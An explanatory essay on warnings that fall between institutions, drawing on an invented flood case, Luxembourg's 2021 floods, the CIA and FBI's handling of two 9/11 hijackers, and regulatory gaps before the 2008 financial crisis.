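# Diffuse responsibility and warnings that no institution owns

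## What does it mean for a warning to have no owner?

To warn someone is to tell them that a serious harm is likely enough to call for a decision. Many warnings fail because they arrive too late or because nobody believes them. Others reach people who believe them, but nobody acts because the danger crosses the boundaries between agencies, firms or countries and none of these has the job of dealing with it. Official inquiries and disaster researchers have found this pattern in terrorism, floods and landslides. The question of whose job it is to act on a warning now also arises for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

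George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, found that specialists agreed on the importance of early warning, even when they differed over policy. But Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of warning in the American intelligence agencies, called the question of whose job a warning is perhaps the least agreed-upon debate in the field.

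An invented case shows how the failure can happen without anyone being lazy or stupid. A river office forecasts that a flood will reach an industrial estate within the week. The fire service knows that one warehouse there stores calcium carbide, which gives off a flammable gas when wet. The planning office knows that a nursery opened next door last year. The river office sends its forecast to the other two, and staff in all three offices read it and believe it, but nobody moves the carbide. The river office is responsible for water levels and has no authority over warehouses. The fire service has inspected the warehouse, found it in order, and regards keeping water out of buildings as flood work. The planners gave the nursery lawful permission and assume that chemical specialists are dealing with the carbide.

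The flood at the warehouse is a cross-cutting risk, a danger whose causes, signs or remedies are the responsibility of several bodies. An office's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that law or a superior gives it. Moving drums ahead of a flood is a gap because it is in nobody's mandate. A matter in several mandates is an overlap, such as the safety of the nursery, which is partly the planners' responsibility and partly the fire service's.

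A gap in responsibility can go unnoticed until an emergency exposes it. In January 2011, 282 millimetres of rain fell in three days at Hall's Gap, in the Australian state of Victoria, and set off flash floods and landslides. *Risk Ownership Framework for Emergency Management Policy and Practice* (Young, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that the state had no dedicated agency for landslides, so authorities had to take on the responsibility in hindsight. An overlap, where several bodies could act, can have the same effect as a gap, because each body may reasonably assume that another is handling the matter. Victoria University's *Risk Ownership for Natural Hazards*, a summary of research findings, reports that where shared ownership is unclear, ownership is highly likely to go unacknowledged.

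The owner of a warning, then, is the body that must receive it, can gather what others know, can assign action and follow it up, and answers for the result. Some definitions of a warning require an owner. Proctor says a warning should go to the specific person or office with the responsibility and authority to act, though he grants that this is an ideal. Taken strictly, his definition would mean that the river office never warned anybody. The broader definition used here includes such messages.

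### A test of ownership

Most of the test comes from the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* (2004), the chapter of its final report on reorganising the government, the commissioners looked back over the chances that agencies had missed to disrupt the plot. In each of them, they wrote, "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case". They went on to spell out what being in charge would have involved, and their sentence yields the first four of these five conditions:

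1. The owner can draw relevant information from any body that holds some.
2. It can assign tasks across those bodies.
3. It tracks whether they carry the tasks out.
4. It can quickly raise an obstacle to someone with the power to remove it.
5. It answers for the result.

The last condition is an addition to the Commission's sentence, although the commissioners did go on to call both responsibility and accountability "diffuse". Without it, a body could hold all the other powers and lose nothing by leaving them unused. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, has a similar condition. As Young and colleagues quote it, the standard defines a risk owner as having both the authority to manage a risk and accountability for doing so. This is slightly weaker, because a body can answer for how it managed a risk without answering for the outcome. The reverse case, in which a body answers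 for the result but has none of the powers, is worse because the body can be blamed for an outcome it could not control.

Many bodies pass part of the test. When the commissioners wrote, the United States already had a Terrorist Threat Integration Center with primary responsibility for analysing terrorist threats. It could pool information, but its rules barred it from any operational authority, so it could not give anyone a task. Such a partial owner may be more misleading than no owner, because outsiders see a body with the right name and stop asking who is in charge.

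Ownership also differs from command. The commissioners imagined a suspected terrorist travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. A new centre would combine what the agencies knew about him, plan the case, and assign tasks to the CIA abroad, border officials at home and the FBI, then follow progress and revise the plan. The agencies would still run their own operations, and if an agency head objected to a task, the dispute could go to the National Security Council and the president. This is more than cooperation, which the commissioners described as one agency defining the problem and then seeking help with it. In the invented town, a river office that asked for help would probably get boats and sandbags, while somebody who looked at the water, the chemical and the nursery together would have asked for a lorry.

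A partly valid objection is that the test leaves out money. Young and colleagues ask of any risk who is responsible, who is accountable and who pays. The test does let an owner raise a lack of funds with a superior as an obstacle, but this helps only if the superior controls a budget. The commissioners saw this danger and wanted the head of their proposed centre to have a say in the counterterrorism budget and in senior appointments, to avoid "great nominal authority and little real power". They also conceded that having a clear owner may concentrate too much power in one place.

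This does not prove that an owner would have stopped the attacks. The Commission based its diagnosis on one inquiry into one failure, made with hindsight. Its finding that each case lacked an owner is good evidence about how the cases went wrong, but weaker evidence about how they would have gone with one.

### Where a warning can stop

A response to a danger takes six stages: someone notices the danger, someone reports it, someone accepts the report as theirs to deal with, someone assesses it, someone decides what to do, and people act. Luxembourg's floods of July 2021, the country's costliest disaster, show several of these stages in unusual detail. Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues (2026) used documents to reconstruct how forecasts moved through the national warning system in *Signals without action*.

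People miss warnings when they think looking for them is somebody else's job. In Proctor's example, analysts who study China may leave China's activity in Africa to the Africa desk, while analysts who study Africa may see it as a China issue that they lack the expertise to judge. He does not conclude that the desks are a mistake, since specialists need boundaries and any boundaries will leave gaps.

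Even when someone notices a danger, they may think that sending the warning is someone else's job. Proctor observes that once an organisation sets up a special warning team, everyone else may assume that the team will do all the warning. Psychologists call this weakened sense of personal duty the diffusion of responsibility. A sender's mandate may also have geographic limits. The European Flood Awareness System issued alerts for the Moselle and other rivers in the region from 10 July. Its criteria for a formal alert include a river basin of at least 2,000 square kilometres upstream, and on 14 July Luxembourg got only an informal notice for one river basin, less than six hours before the worst of the flooding.

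People can receive a message without thinking it is meant for them. The 9/11 Commission found that CIA officials thought a 1998 call to arms from their own director was meant for the other intelligence agencies, while the head of one of those agencies thought it was meant for the CIA. In Luxembourg, the fire and rescue service sent a text message to municipal officials on the afternoon of 14 July. The text mentioned conditions at the orange level, the second highest, but did not contain the word "alert".

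With cross-cutting risks, the lack of an owner probably does the most harm during assessment, because no single piece of information looks decisive. By 11 July an index that compares a forecast with normal weather had reached 0.8 for Luxembourg, a very strong signal of extreme rain. Forecasters reviewed such figures internally, but the figures had no official role in setting alert levels, which depended on rainfall at one station, Findel. The threshold there for a red alert was 80 millimetres in 24 hours or 45 in six. Another station, about 12 kilometres away, recorded 105.8 millimetres in a day, but this did not affect the official level. The agricultural service ran more than 35 other stations, all outside the warning protocol. Da Costa and colleagues conclude that officials may have seen the signals but had no procedure for using them.

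After a warning is issued, someone has to decide whether to act on it. Luxembourg's weather service could publish a warning but could not activate an emergency plan. Water officials issued a red flood alert at 17:20 UTC on 14 July. The Crisis Unit, which brings the agencies together, could start only after the High Commissioner for National Protection had made an evaluation and the Prime Minister had given approval. It first met at midnight, more than six hours after the red alert by the researchers' count, when rescue crews were already in the field. The flood and severe-weather plans also overlapped. The flood plan assigns flash floods to the severe-weather plan, so the unit began work under the severe-weather plan, whose alert was still at orange.

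By the test above, Luxembourg had an owner, since it had a central body for coordinating crises and a Prime Minister who could convene the agencies. But no one owned the warning in the days before the red alert, when forecasters were worried and there was still time to act. This conclusion calls for some caution because Da Costa and colleagues worked from public records and could not see informal discussions. One of the failures was also purely technical, as an expired security certificate stopped a phone alert from going out. Nor do earlier alerts guarantee safety. Services in neighbouring countries issued red alerts on 13 July, a day before Luxembourg, yet more than 180 people died in Germany, where the flooding was far worse.

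Finally, someone needs to check that people act on the warning. Proctor cites a study suggesting that even when analysts had warned of a threat and set indicators to watch for it, follow-up was often insufficient, possibly because they were under pressure to move on to the next topic. But this last stage can also fail for reasons unrelated to ownership. PrepareCenter's *Reaching the Last Mile Webinar4 Recap* (2026) summarises research on heat in Nigerian informal settlements, flooding in Kenya and a cyclone in Malawi. People there had largely received the warnings, understood them and wanted to act, but they often lacked the money, infrastructure or specific guidance to do so. Naming an owner would help them only if the owner provided some of these.

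### Disbelief and refusal

The term "ownerless" is useful only if it applies to some unheeded warnings and not others. Two other failures look similar from the outside but need different remedies.

A warning may fail because the people who receive it do not believe it. Better evidence helps in such cases, and so does a better messenger. Proctor notes that leaders may accept bad news more readily from a trusted friend than from an analyst. Neither remedy would have changed anything in the invented town, where everyone already believed the forecast.

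A warning may also reach a clear owner who considers it and decides not to act. Proctor counts a warning as successful if it produces at least a distinct decision, whether or not action follows, so by his standard a refused warning has succeeded. This is a sensible standard because responses cost money, most threats never materialise, and an owner who acted on every alarm would soon run out of resources for the serious ones. A refusal may be wrong, even disastrously, but somebody made it and can be asked for reasons.

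When leaders respond weakly to a warning, the failure is closer to refusal than to the lack of an owner. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, written by someone with experience of the run-up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, describes a correct and very public American warning, which the CIA director flew to Moscow to deliver in person. According to the article, the policy response still fell short of the warning's clarity and urgency. This is one participant's opinion, but if it is right, the fault lay in what leaders did with a warning they had, and a new coordinating office would have been a poor remedy.

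A rough way to tell the three apart is to ask each recipient whether they thought the warning was true and whether they thought it was theirs to deal with. People who answer no to the first question disbelieved it. Those who answer yes to both but did nothing refused or neglected it. If everyone thought the warning was true but belonged to somebody else, it had no owner.

The answers need careful handling because claiming to have believed "it was not my job" can be self-serving. Officials may also deny afterwards that there was any usable warning. Luxembourg's Prime Minister maintained that no one could have predicted the extent of the flooding. Da Costa and colleagues accept that nobody could have forecast the precise local effects, but point out that the broader signal of extreme rain had been present for days. The categories also overlap, because an office with no mandate over a danger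 has little reason to study it closely, and people who have not studied a danger can easily doubt it.

### Future tasks and past blame

"Responsible" has two meanings that are easily confused. Forward-looking responsibility is a task, such as the fire service's job of moving the drums by Friday. Backward-looking responsibility is a judgment about something that has already happened, such as blaming the fire service for the explosion. The test of ownership concerns the task, and one can apply it before anything has gone wrong and without judging anyone's character.

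Responsibility for handling future warnings can be entirely separate from blame for past failures. When the 9/11 Commission presented its report, its chairman, Thomas Kean, described failures over many years and administrations and held "no single individual" responsible, as PBS News Hour's *Final 9/11 Report Cites Need for One Intelligence Chief* (2004) recorded. The Commission's report also called for a centre to take charge of such cases in future. When many people have each contributed a little to a disaster, it may be impossible to divide the blame fairly, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. But one body can be given the task for next time without settling how to divide the blame.

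The fifth condition does tie the two together, because a body that answers for the result must expect questions afterwards. But answering for a result means explaining it and accepting an outside judgment of one's conduct, and that judgment may be favourable. An owner can gather the right information, assign the right tasks and still fail through bad luck. Proctor similarly allows that people who warn may be wrong "for the right reasons". If every bad outcome counted as proof of fault, agencies would have a strong motive to push the next cross-cutting risk into another agency's mandate.

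## How did warnings before 11 September 2001 get lost between the CIA and the FBI?

On 11 September 2001 nineteen men from al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's jihadist network, hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA had known about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, for about twenty months. Both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA gathers intelligence abroad and the FBI investigates terrorism at home, so once the two men had American visas the case needed both agencies. The FBI began looking for the men less than three weeks before the attacks.

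### From Kuala Lumpur to Los Angeles

The warnings began at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In late 1999 its analysts studied messages about a Khalid, a Nawaf and a Salem, and officials suspected that "something nefarious might be afoot". The NSA's older records would have suggested Nawaf's surname, but nobody looked. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on what the government might have done differently, explains that the NSA saw itself as a support service for agencies such as the CIA and waited for them to ask. With the surname, somebody could have learned from the State Department that Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi had obtained American visas in the same Saudi city at almost the same time.

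In early January 2000 the CIA watched Mihdhar attend a meeting of al-Qaeda operatives in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. *Spying Blind*, by the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007), reports that by the end of the meeting the agency had his photograph, full name and passport number, and knew that he held a multiple-entry US visa. On 8 January he, Hazmi and a third man, Khallad, flew to Bangkok. The request to follow them arrived after they had disappeared into the city. On 12 January the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit was still telling his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January.

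The CIA could have told the FBI about Mihdhar's visa or asked the State Department to put him on its watchlist of suspected terrorists, which embassies and border officials consulted, but it did neither. Zegart found that CIA officers had no formal training in watchlisting and no habit of doing it, and one employee told congressional investigators that watchlisting was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit. Someone at the CIA discussed Mihdhar's activities in Malaysia with two FBI employees that month but did not mention his visa.

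Before the attacks, the CIA drafted a report to the FBI about Mihdhar's travel and visa but did not send it. Investigators for the Justice Department's Inspector General, who examined the FBI's side of the case in *Two September 11 Hijackers*, found the draft in February 2004.

The FBI also had people inside the bin Laden unit, with access to the CIA's internal cables. One of them, a deputy chief, tried to read all the unit's incoming cables but found there were too many. He left in January 2000, and his post stood empty until July. His successor did not think reading all the cables was his job, and an agent from the FBI's New York office chose which ones to read mostly by their subject lines. The FBI could therefore have learned about the visa from the cables, but it was nobody's job there to look for it.

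In early March 2000 the CIA's Bangkok office reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened the cable, but the desk officer who had followed the case in January had moved on to other work. Again nobody told the FBI or the State Department. The two men settled in San Diego under their real names, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. For a time they lived with an FBI informant. The agent who handled the informant later told Congress that, with the CIA's information, his office would have given the pair "the full court press". Zegart rightly treats this as speculation after the event, but the agent would at least have known whom to ask about.

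### Four chances in 2001

Mihdhar went back to Yemen in June 2000, so a watchlist entry might still have kept him out of the United States in the first half of 2001. *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on 2001, identifies four occasions on which the CIA, the FBI or both could have resumed the search.

In October 2000, al-Qaeda bombed the USS Cole, an American warship, in Yemen and killed seventeen sailors. During the investigation the following January, an informant whom the CIA and the FBI shared identified Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This connected Mihdhar to a man who had killed Americans. But the informant spoke almost no English, the FBI agent present did not understand his languages, and the CIA officer usually did not translate for the agent. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the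 FBI's investigators could not see. The CIA officer may not have understood its significance, and the CIA did not renew its search for Mihdhar.

In May, as reports of an imminent attack multiplied, a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the commissioners call "John", reread the old cables. He saw that Mihdhar had a visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and concluded that "something bad was definitely up". He did not ask his FBI colleagues to check whether either man was in the United States. He was thinking about Malaysia and where in Southeast Asia the next attack might come.

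On 11 June an FBI analyst, "Jane", and a CIA analyst, "Dave", met the FBI's Cole investigators in New York. Jane showed them three photographs from Kuala Lumpur, including one of Mihdhar, and the agents wanted to know why anyone had been following these people. Jane had only some NSA reports, which she could not freely share with criminal investigators. Dave knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and the link to Khallad, but said nothing because he believed a CIA analyst had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would speak up if he knew anything. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew into New York.

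The last chance came from work that "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, was doing in her free time at John's request. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and immediately understood its significance. The next day the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. At Mary's request, the CIA had both men put on the watchlist on 24 August (Zegart gives the 23rd), and Jane took charge of the search inside the United States. Jane urged the New York office to start quickly, but she did not send her written request until 28 August, and she marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days. The request went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and a hotel, and sent a request to Los Angeles on 11 September. That night, according to Zegart, the FBI found Mihdhar's correct address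 within hours, using only his name and public sources.

### What the wall forbade

"The wall" was the nickname for laws and internal guidelines that separated counterterrorism intelligence investigations, which looked for future attacks, from criminal investigations, which sought to convict people for past ones. The guidelines regulated how information passed between the two, partly to stop prosecutors from using intelligence warrants to collect evidence for trials. The division was mainly within the FBI, not between the FBI and the CIA.

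One of the Cole investigators read Jane's request in late August and wanted to join the search. She told him he could not because he was a criminal agent, and she believed he also had to destroy his copy. He asked her to get a legal opinion, and she later reported that only intelligence agents could look for Mihdhar or be present at any interview with him. The agent replied angrily that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand why the FBI had held back.

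The rules allowed the agent to look for Mihdhar. The FBI was seeking Mihdhar over the Cole bombing, so the agent could have searched under the open criminal case, and the NSA had approved the release of its information to the agent. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused. Zegart goes further, arguing that the legal barriers were low but that FBI staff, used to protecting evidence for trial, had come to believe that criminal and intelligence cases had to stay apart. In June there had been a real restriction on Jane's NSA reports, though the Justice Department could have lifted it.

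This mistake had serious consequences because most of the experienced people were on the criminal side. From October 2000 to June 2001, the New York office's bin Laden squad had only one intelligence agent, who described himself as its "leper". The agent assigned to search for Mihdhar had been on the squad for less than eight weeks.

But the wall does not explain what happened in 2000, because none of its rules stopped the CIA from putting a name on a watchlist or telling the FBI about a visa.

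### Phoenix and Minneapolis

Other FBI offices also had leads that summer. On 10 July Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, sent headquarters and New York a memo about the number of suspected extremists at civil aviation schools in Arizona. He thought bin Laden might be sending students there. He wanted headquarters to list such schools, contact them, seek visa information on applicants and discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies. Headquarters could have ordered all of this. But the managers he addressed the memo to did not see it until after the attacks, and it reached only one other field office.

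Zegart reports that the main suspect in the memo was an associate of Hani Hanjour, one of the hijackers. Williams had opened an investigation of him, but the FBI closed it because the man was abroad, and it had no arrangement with the border agencies that would have alerted it to his return. However, Williams was worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots, and the commissioners doubted that prompt action on his proposals would have uncovered the plot. They thought it might have made the FBI take its next lead more seriously.

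A lead came from Minneapolis on 15 August 2001. Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying, was training on a Boeing 747 simulator, and local agents suspected that he was planning a hijacking. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but to get a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act they had to show that he was working for a foreign power. French officials linked him to a Chechen rebel leader, but FBI headquarters judged that this was not enough. When a Minneapolis supervisor said he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, a headquarters agent replied that this was not going to happen. Headquarters had received the warning and could have acted on it but thought it was weak, so the failure was closer to disbelief than to a lack of ownership.

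Information that other people had about Moussaoui might have changed the FBI's assessment of him. Ahmed Ressam, an al-Qaeda associate, had been caught by a customs inspector in December 1999 on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport. He was cooperating with investigators and could have identified Moussaoui from training camps in Afghanistan, but nobody asked him. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, heard about Moussaoui's arrest on 23 August 2001 in a briefing called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as an FBI case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, did not hear of the arrest until 11 September.

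### A foreign threat to domestic targets

None of the people working on these leads connected them to the alarm at the top of the government. By late June, intelligence reports were predicting "spectacular" attacks with many casualties. The military put troops in six countries on the highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. Foreign governments detained several suspects. The agencies that worked overseas had dealt with such threats before and had a "playbook", as one White House official told the 9/11 Commission.

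The domestic agencies had no such plan. On 5 July, officials from immigration, customs, aviation, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the FBI attended a briefing with Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator. Attendees remembered being told not to pass the information on, but a White House official remembered telling them to take it back to their agencies and "do what you can". The immigration representative asked for a summary to send to field offices but never got one. Two weeks later, Pickard told the heads of the FBI's field offices to have evidence teams ready in case of an attack, but did not ask them to look for a plot. The Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines 27 special security briefings between May and the attacks, none of which discussed suicide hijackings.

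Senior officials each had some reason to think that someone else was dealing with the threat at home. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and her deputy did not believe that coordinating domestic agencies was their job, and relied on Clarke's group to do it. Clarke thought the domestic agencies knew that an attack could come inside the country. Attorney General John Ashcroft assumed that the FBI was doing whatever was necessary. President Bush was heartened to read in his 6 August intelligence briefing that the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations it considered related to bin Laden. FBI officials later admitted that this figure was exaggerated.

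The weak response at home was partly reasonable, since the reports gave few details and most of them pointed abroad. But the 9/11 Commission found that U.S. agencies responsible for foreign intelligence were watching for attacks overseas, while domestic agencies were waiting for signs of terrorist cells already in the country. It concluded that "No one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets." This was a gap, in the sense used for the invented flood. The general warning reached people who believed it but were not responsible for the domestic response. The details about Mihdhar and Hazmi hardly became a warning, because until late August nobody who saw their importance passed them to anyone who could search for the men.

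### Was the missing manager the cause?

The 9/11 Commission thought the underlying problem was that each case lacked an owner. Public discussion after the attacks centred on failures to share information and "connect the dots", which the Commission considered "the symptoms, not the disease". It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who all order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to make them work as a team.

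The best evidence in The 9/11 Commission Report is what CIA managers said about the Kuala Lumpur operation. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, told the commission that everyone involved was responsible. He emphasized the field office tracking the suspects at the time, but also said that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center was supposed to manage all the parts of the operation. The Center's director remembered the operation as interesting but "not heavy water yet". The head of the al-Qaeda unit, who worked under him, did not think it was his job to direct what should be done.

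This explanation works well for 2000. An official responsible for finding the travellers would have recognised that the March cable contained the information he needed. The explanation also fits the New York meeting, where Jane and Dave each knew part of the story and neither was responsible for putting it together. It is less convincing for August 2001, because Jane had taken responsibility for the search and still misread the rules and marked her request as routine. A defender of the Commission could reply that she only partly owned the search. She could ask New York for help but could not decide how many agents it assigned, and nobody told senior managers at either agency about the search.

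Zegart agrees that nobody was in charge, but sees this as one result of a deeper failure to adapt after the Cold War. The CIA had organised itself around regions and the FBI around 56 largely independent field offices. Officers had learned to protect secrets, and they won promotion by staying inside their own agency or, at the FBI, by closing criminal cases. Officials had known about such weaknesses for years. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. By Zegart's count, the government successfully carried out 35 and took no action on 268.

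She is also sceptical that better leadership would have been enough. In the weeks before the millennium celebrations, President Clinton's national security adviser held daily meetings on terrorism, and the commissioners judged that the government seemed to work together. Yet the customs inspector who stopped Ressam was not on any special alert, and the commissioners agreed that the heightened alert in Washington had played no role in his detention. Robert Mueller, who took over the FBI a week before the attacks, had strong political support and made computers a priority. More than three years later, he had to tell Congress that a new $170 million electronic filing system did not work.

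The two explanations are mostly compatible, but they lead to different expectations about the Commission's proposed National Counterterrorism Center. If Zegart is right, a case manager would still have had to rely on agencies that could not readily search one another's databases and did not reward cooperation. The August search supports her on this point, since it went wrong even after someone had taken it on.

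### How much was visible at the time?

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote soon after the attacks that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures". Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued against the Commission that such failures are partly unavoidable and that the clues look clear only in hindsight. Both drew on an idea from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which argued that American officials had signs of the coming Japanese attack but could not tell them apart from the irrelevant information around them. According to Zegart, the NSA later intercepted about 200 million items in a working day and processed less than one per cent of them. The FBI's former counterterrorism chief recalled threats against shopping malls and power plants as well as aircraft.

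Zegart's best reply is that the CIA had already picked Mihdhar and his companions out of this mass. Officials thought the Kuala Lumpur meeting important enough to send regular updates to the national security adviser, the director of the FBI and Tenet. "The signal was not missed," she writes. "It was found and then lost." This is a good answer for Mihdhar and Hazmi, but a much weaker one for the Phoenix memo, whose significance was far from obvious.

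Zegart's other main argument is weaker. She counts 23 missed opportunities, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI, and argues that missing all of them shows something fundamental was broken. The Commission listed ten opportunities, and the Inspector General found five occasions when the FBI learned about the two men or could have learned more. The totals differ mainly because the counts divide events differently. For example, Zegart counts the Phoenix memo three times and lists Moussaoui's arrest under both agencies. Her list also includes only missed opportunities, while a fair success rate would have to include the leads that the agencies handled well.

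It is also uncertain whether better handling would have prevented the attacks. The 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi would have been enough on its own, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. It thought that detaining the two in August could have derailed the plot, but finding them in time would have taken luck as well as skill.

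The defence that mistakes look obvious only in hindsight is much weaker when applied to how the agencies handled information they already had. The New York agent protested about the wall before the attacks. In January 2000 the CIA already wanted to identify the men in Kuala Lumpur, and it could have learned Hazmi's probable full name by asking the NSA.

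## Why did no regulator treat the build-up to the 2008 financial crisis as its own concern?

In 2007 and 2008, losses on American home loans spread to banks and insurers in many countries. Lenders stopped trusting one another, large firms ran out of cash, and governments had to rescue them. Many officials and economists had warned that investors were underestimating risk. But regulators mostly supervised particular firms or markets, and much of the danger came from the connections between them.

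Economists call this danger systemic risk. Suppose ten banks own bonds backed by home loans, and all of them buy protection from the same insurer against losses on those bonds. An examiner at any one bank finds that it has covered its risk. An examiner at the insurer finds ten contracts, each very unlikely to lead to a payout. Every firm looks sound on its own, and no examiner has the job of adding up the contracts. But if house prices fall across the country, all ten banks will claim at once and the insurer will not be able to pay.

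Fear can do similar damage. Banks lend for years but borrow for much shorter periods, so they depend on other lenders to keep renewing their loans. As the Oxford economist Alan Morrison told British MPs, "When market participants stop believing in one another, liquidity dries up". A bank can lose liquidity, or ready access to cash, within days, even if most of its borrowers are still repaying their loans.

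### Who supervised what in the United States

The legal form of an American firm largely determined who supervised it. The main divisions before the crisis were roughly these:

| Authority | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Companies that owned banks, and some state-chartered banks |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Nationally chartered banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Deposit insurance, and other state-chartered banks |
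| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Savings banks, known as thrifts, and the companies that owned them |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Stock and bond markets, brokers and, from 2004, the largest investment banks |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures markets |
| Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
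| State governments | Insurers, and many mortgage lenders that were not banks |

None of these bodies had the task of watching the financial system as a whole. Large firms often had several supervisors, while private trading in derivatives was deliberately left almost unregulated.

### Brooksley Born's questions about derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. People trade some derivatives on public exchanges. They arrange others privately, or "over the counter", which makes it hard for outsiders to see who owes what to whom.

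In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, asked for comments on how the agency should treat over-the-counter derivatives. She thought "substantial changes" in the market required a review of the agency's rules (CFTC, 1998). Three more powerful officials, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt, objected the same day. In a joint statement, they expressed "grave concerns", questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction and said they were prepared to seek legislation (U.S. Treasury Department, 1998). They wanted "the entire regulatory community" to address the matter with Congress.

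The three officials had a serious legal argument. American law generally required futures to trade on an exchange, so if a regulator or court decided that some private contracts were really futures, the losing side might be able to refuse to pay. The officials feared that even asking whether these contracts were futures would unsettle existing ones.

The Treasury then proposed legislation to restrain the CFTC, and the House considered a similar bill. In July, Born warned a House committee that the House bill would stop her agency from acting in market emergencies (*Testimony of Brooksley Born Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, 1998). Six days later, she told senators that she had significant concerns about the Treasury's version too.

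That autumn Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. Even so, Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules for these contracts. The chairmen of the two congressional agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, asked a working group of the main financial regulators for advice. One of the chairmen later told a Senate hearing that they did so because of the fund's near collapse and the prospect that the CFTC might regulate derivatives "unilaterally". Born left office in 1999, and the group agreed unanimously on its recommendations. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from regulation by both the CFTC and the SEC. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the law also barred states from regulating the contracts that later ruined the insurer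 AIG, even though these resembled insurance.

Born did not predict the 2008 crisis, and the mortgage derivatives that mattered most in it hardly existed in 1998. Nobody knows what rules she would have written, or whether a small agency could have enforced them against the largest banks. But her agency had offered to take on the question, and other authorities and Congress stopped it. By the test used for Luxembourg's floods, her warning was refused. Because of that refusal, no institution owned later warnings about the same market.

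### How AIG could look safe

American International Group (AIG) was mainly an insurance company, with operations in 130 countries and $1 trillion of assets at the end of 2007. Its AIG Financial Products unit, which held about a tenth of these assets, sold protection against losses on loans and bonds through contracts called credit default swaps. Michael Finn, a regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), later explained how this worked to a congressional panel in *Statement of Michael E. Finn regarding American International Group* (Finn, 2010). The OTS faced heavy criticism over AIG, so Finn had a reason to defend the agency, but some of the facts he gave weaken his defence.

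The business worked in five steps:

1. A bank owned a bundle of loans or bonds, often backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. It paid AIG a fee for protection against losses.
2. AIG covered only the safest layer. Other investors took the first losses, and AIG would pay only after losses had used up every layer below its own, including one with the top credit rating, AAA.
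3. The parent company guaranteed the unit's promises. Banks could therefore rely on AIG's own AAA rating.
4. The contracts could require AIG to hand over cash as security if the investments lost value. This could happen long before actual losses reached AIG's layer.
5. Subprime borrowers began to default in 2007 and the investments fell in value. Banks then demanded their cash.

The unit's managers had noticed that lenders were becoming less careful, and they stopped selling this protection in December 2005. By then AIG had $80 billion of obligations.

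AIG's insurance companies had made a similar bet. They lent bonds to other firms in return for cash, which they had to repay or renew every two weeks on average. Firms usually keep such cash in safe short-term investments, but AIG's insurers put much of it into longer-term mortgage securities. State regulators had approved the agreements governing this lending but had no power over the swaps. When mortgage securities fell in value, AIG ran short of cash in both businesses at the same time, and only a supervisor of the whole group could add up the two needs.

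The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised AIG because AIG had opened a small savings bank in 2000. The bank had about $1.1 billion in assets, roughly 0.1 per cent of the group's total, but by law, owning it placed the parent company under the OTS. According to Insurance Journal, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009 to investigate the crisis, thought AIG had picked a weak regulator.

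The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) examined AIG every year, and from 2006 it also brought together foreign and state supervisors to discuss the group. It grew more critical of AIG's risk management and control over its derivatives unit, and in March 2008 it downgraded the company's supervisory rating. In August, though, OTS officials told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they were "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the New York Fed disagreed, but it did not supervise AIG. On 16 September the New York Fed lent the company $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80 per cent. Government commitments to AIG eventually exceeded $180 billion.

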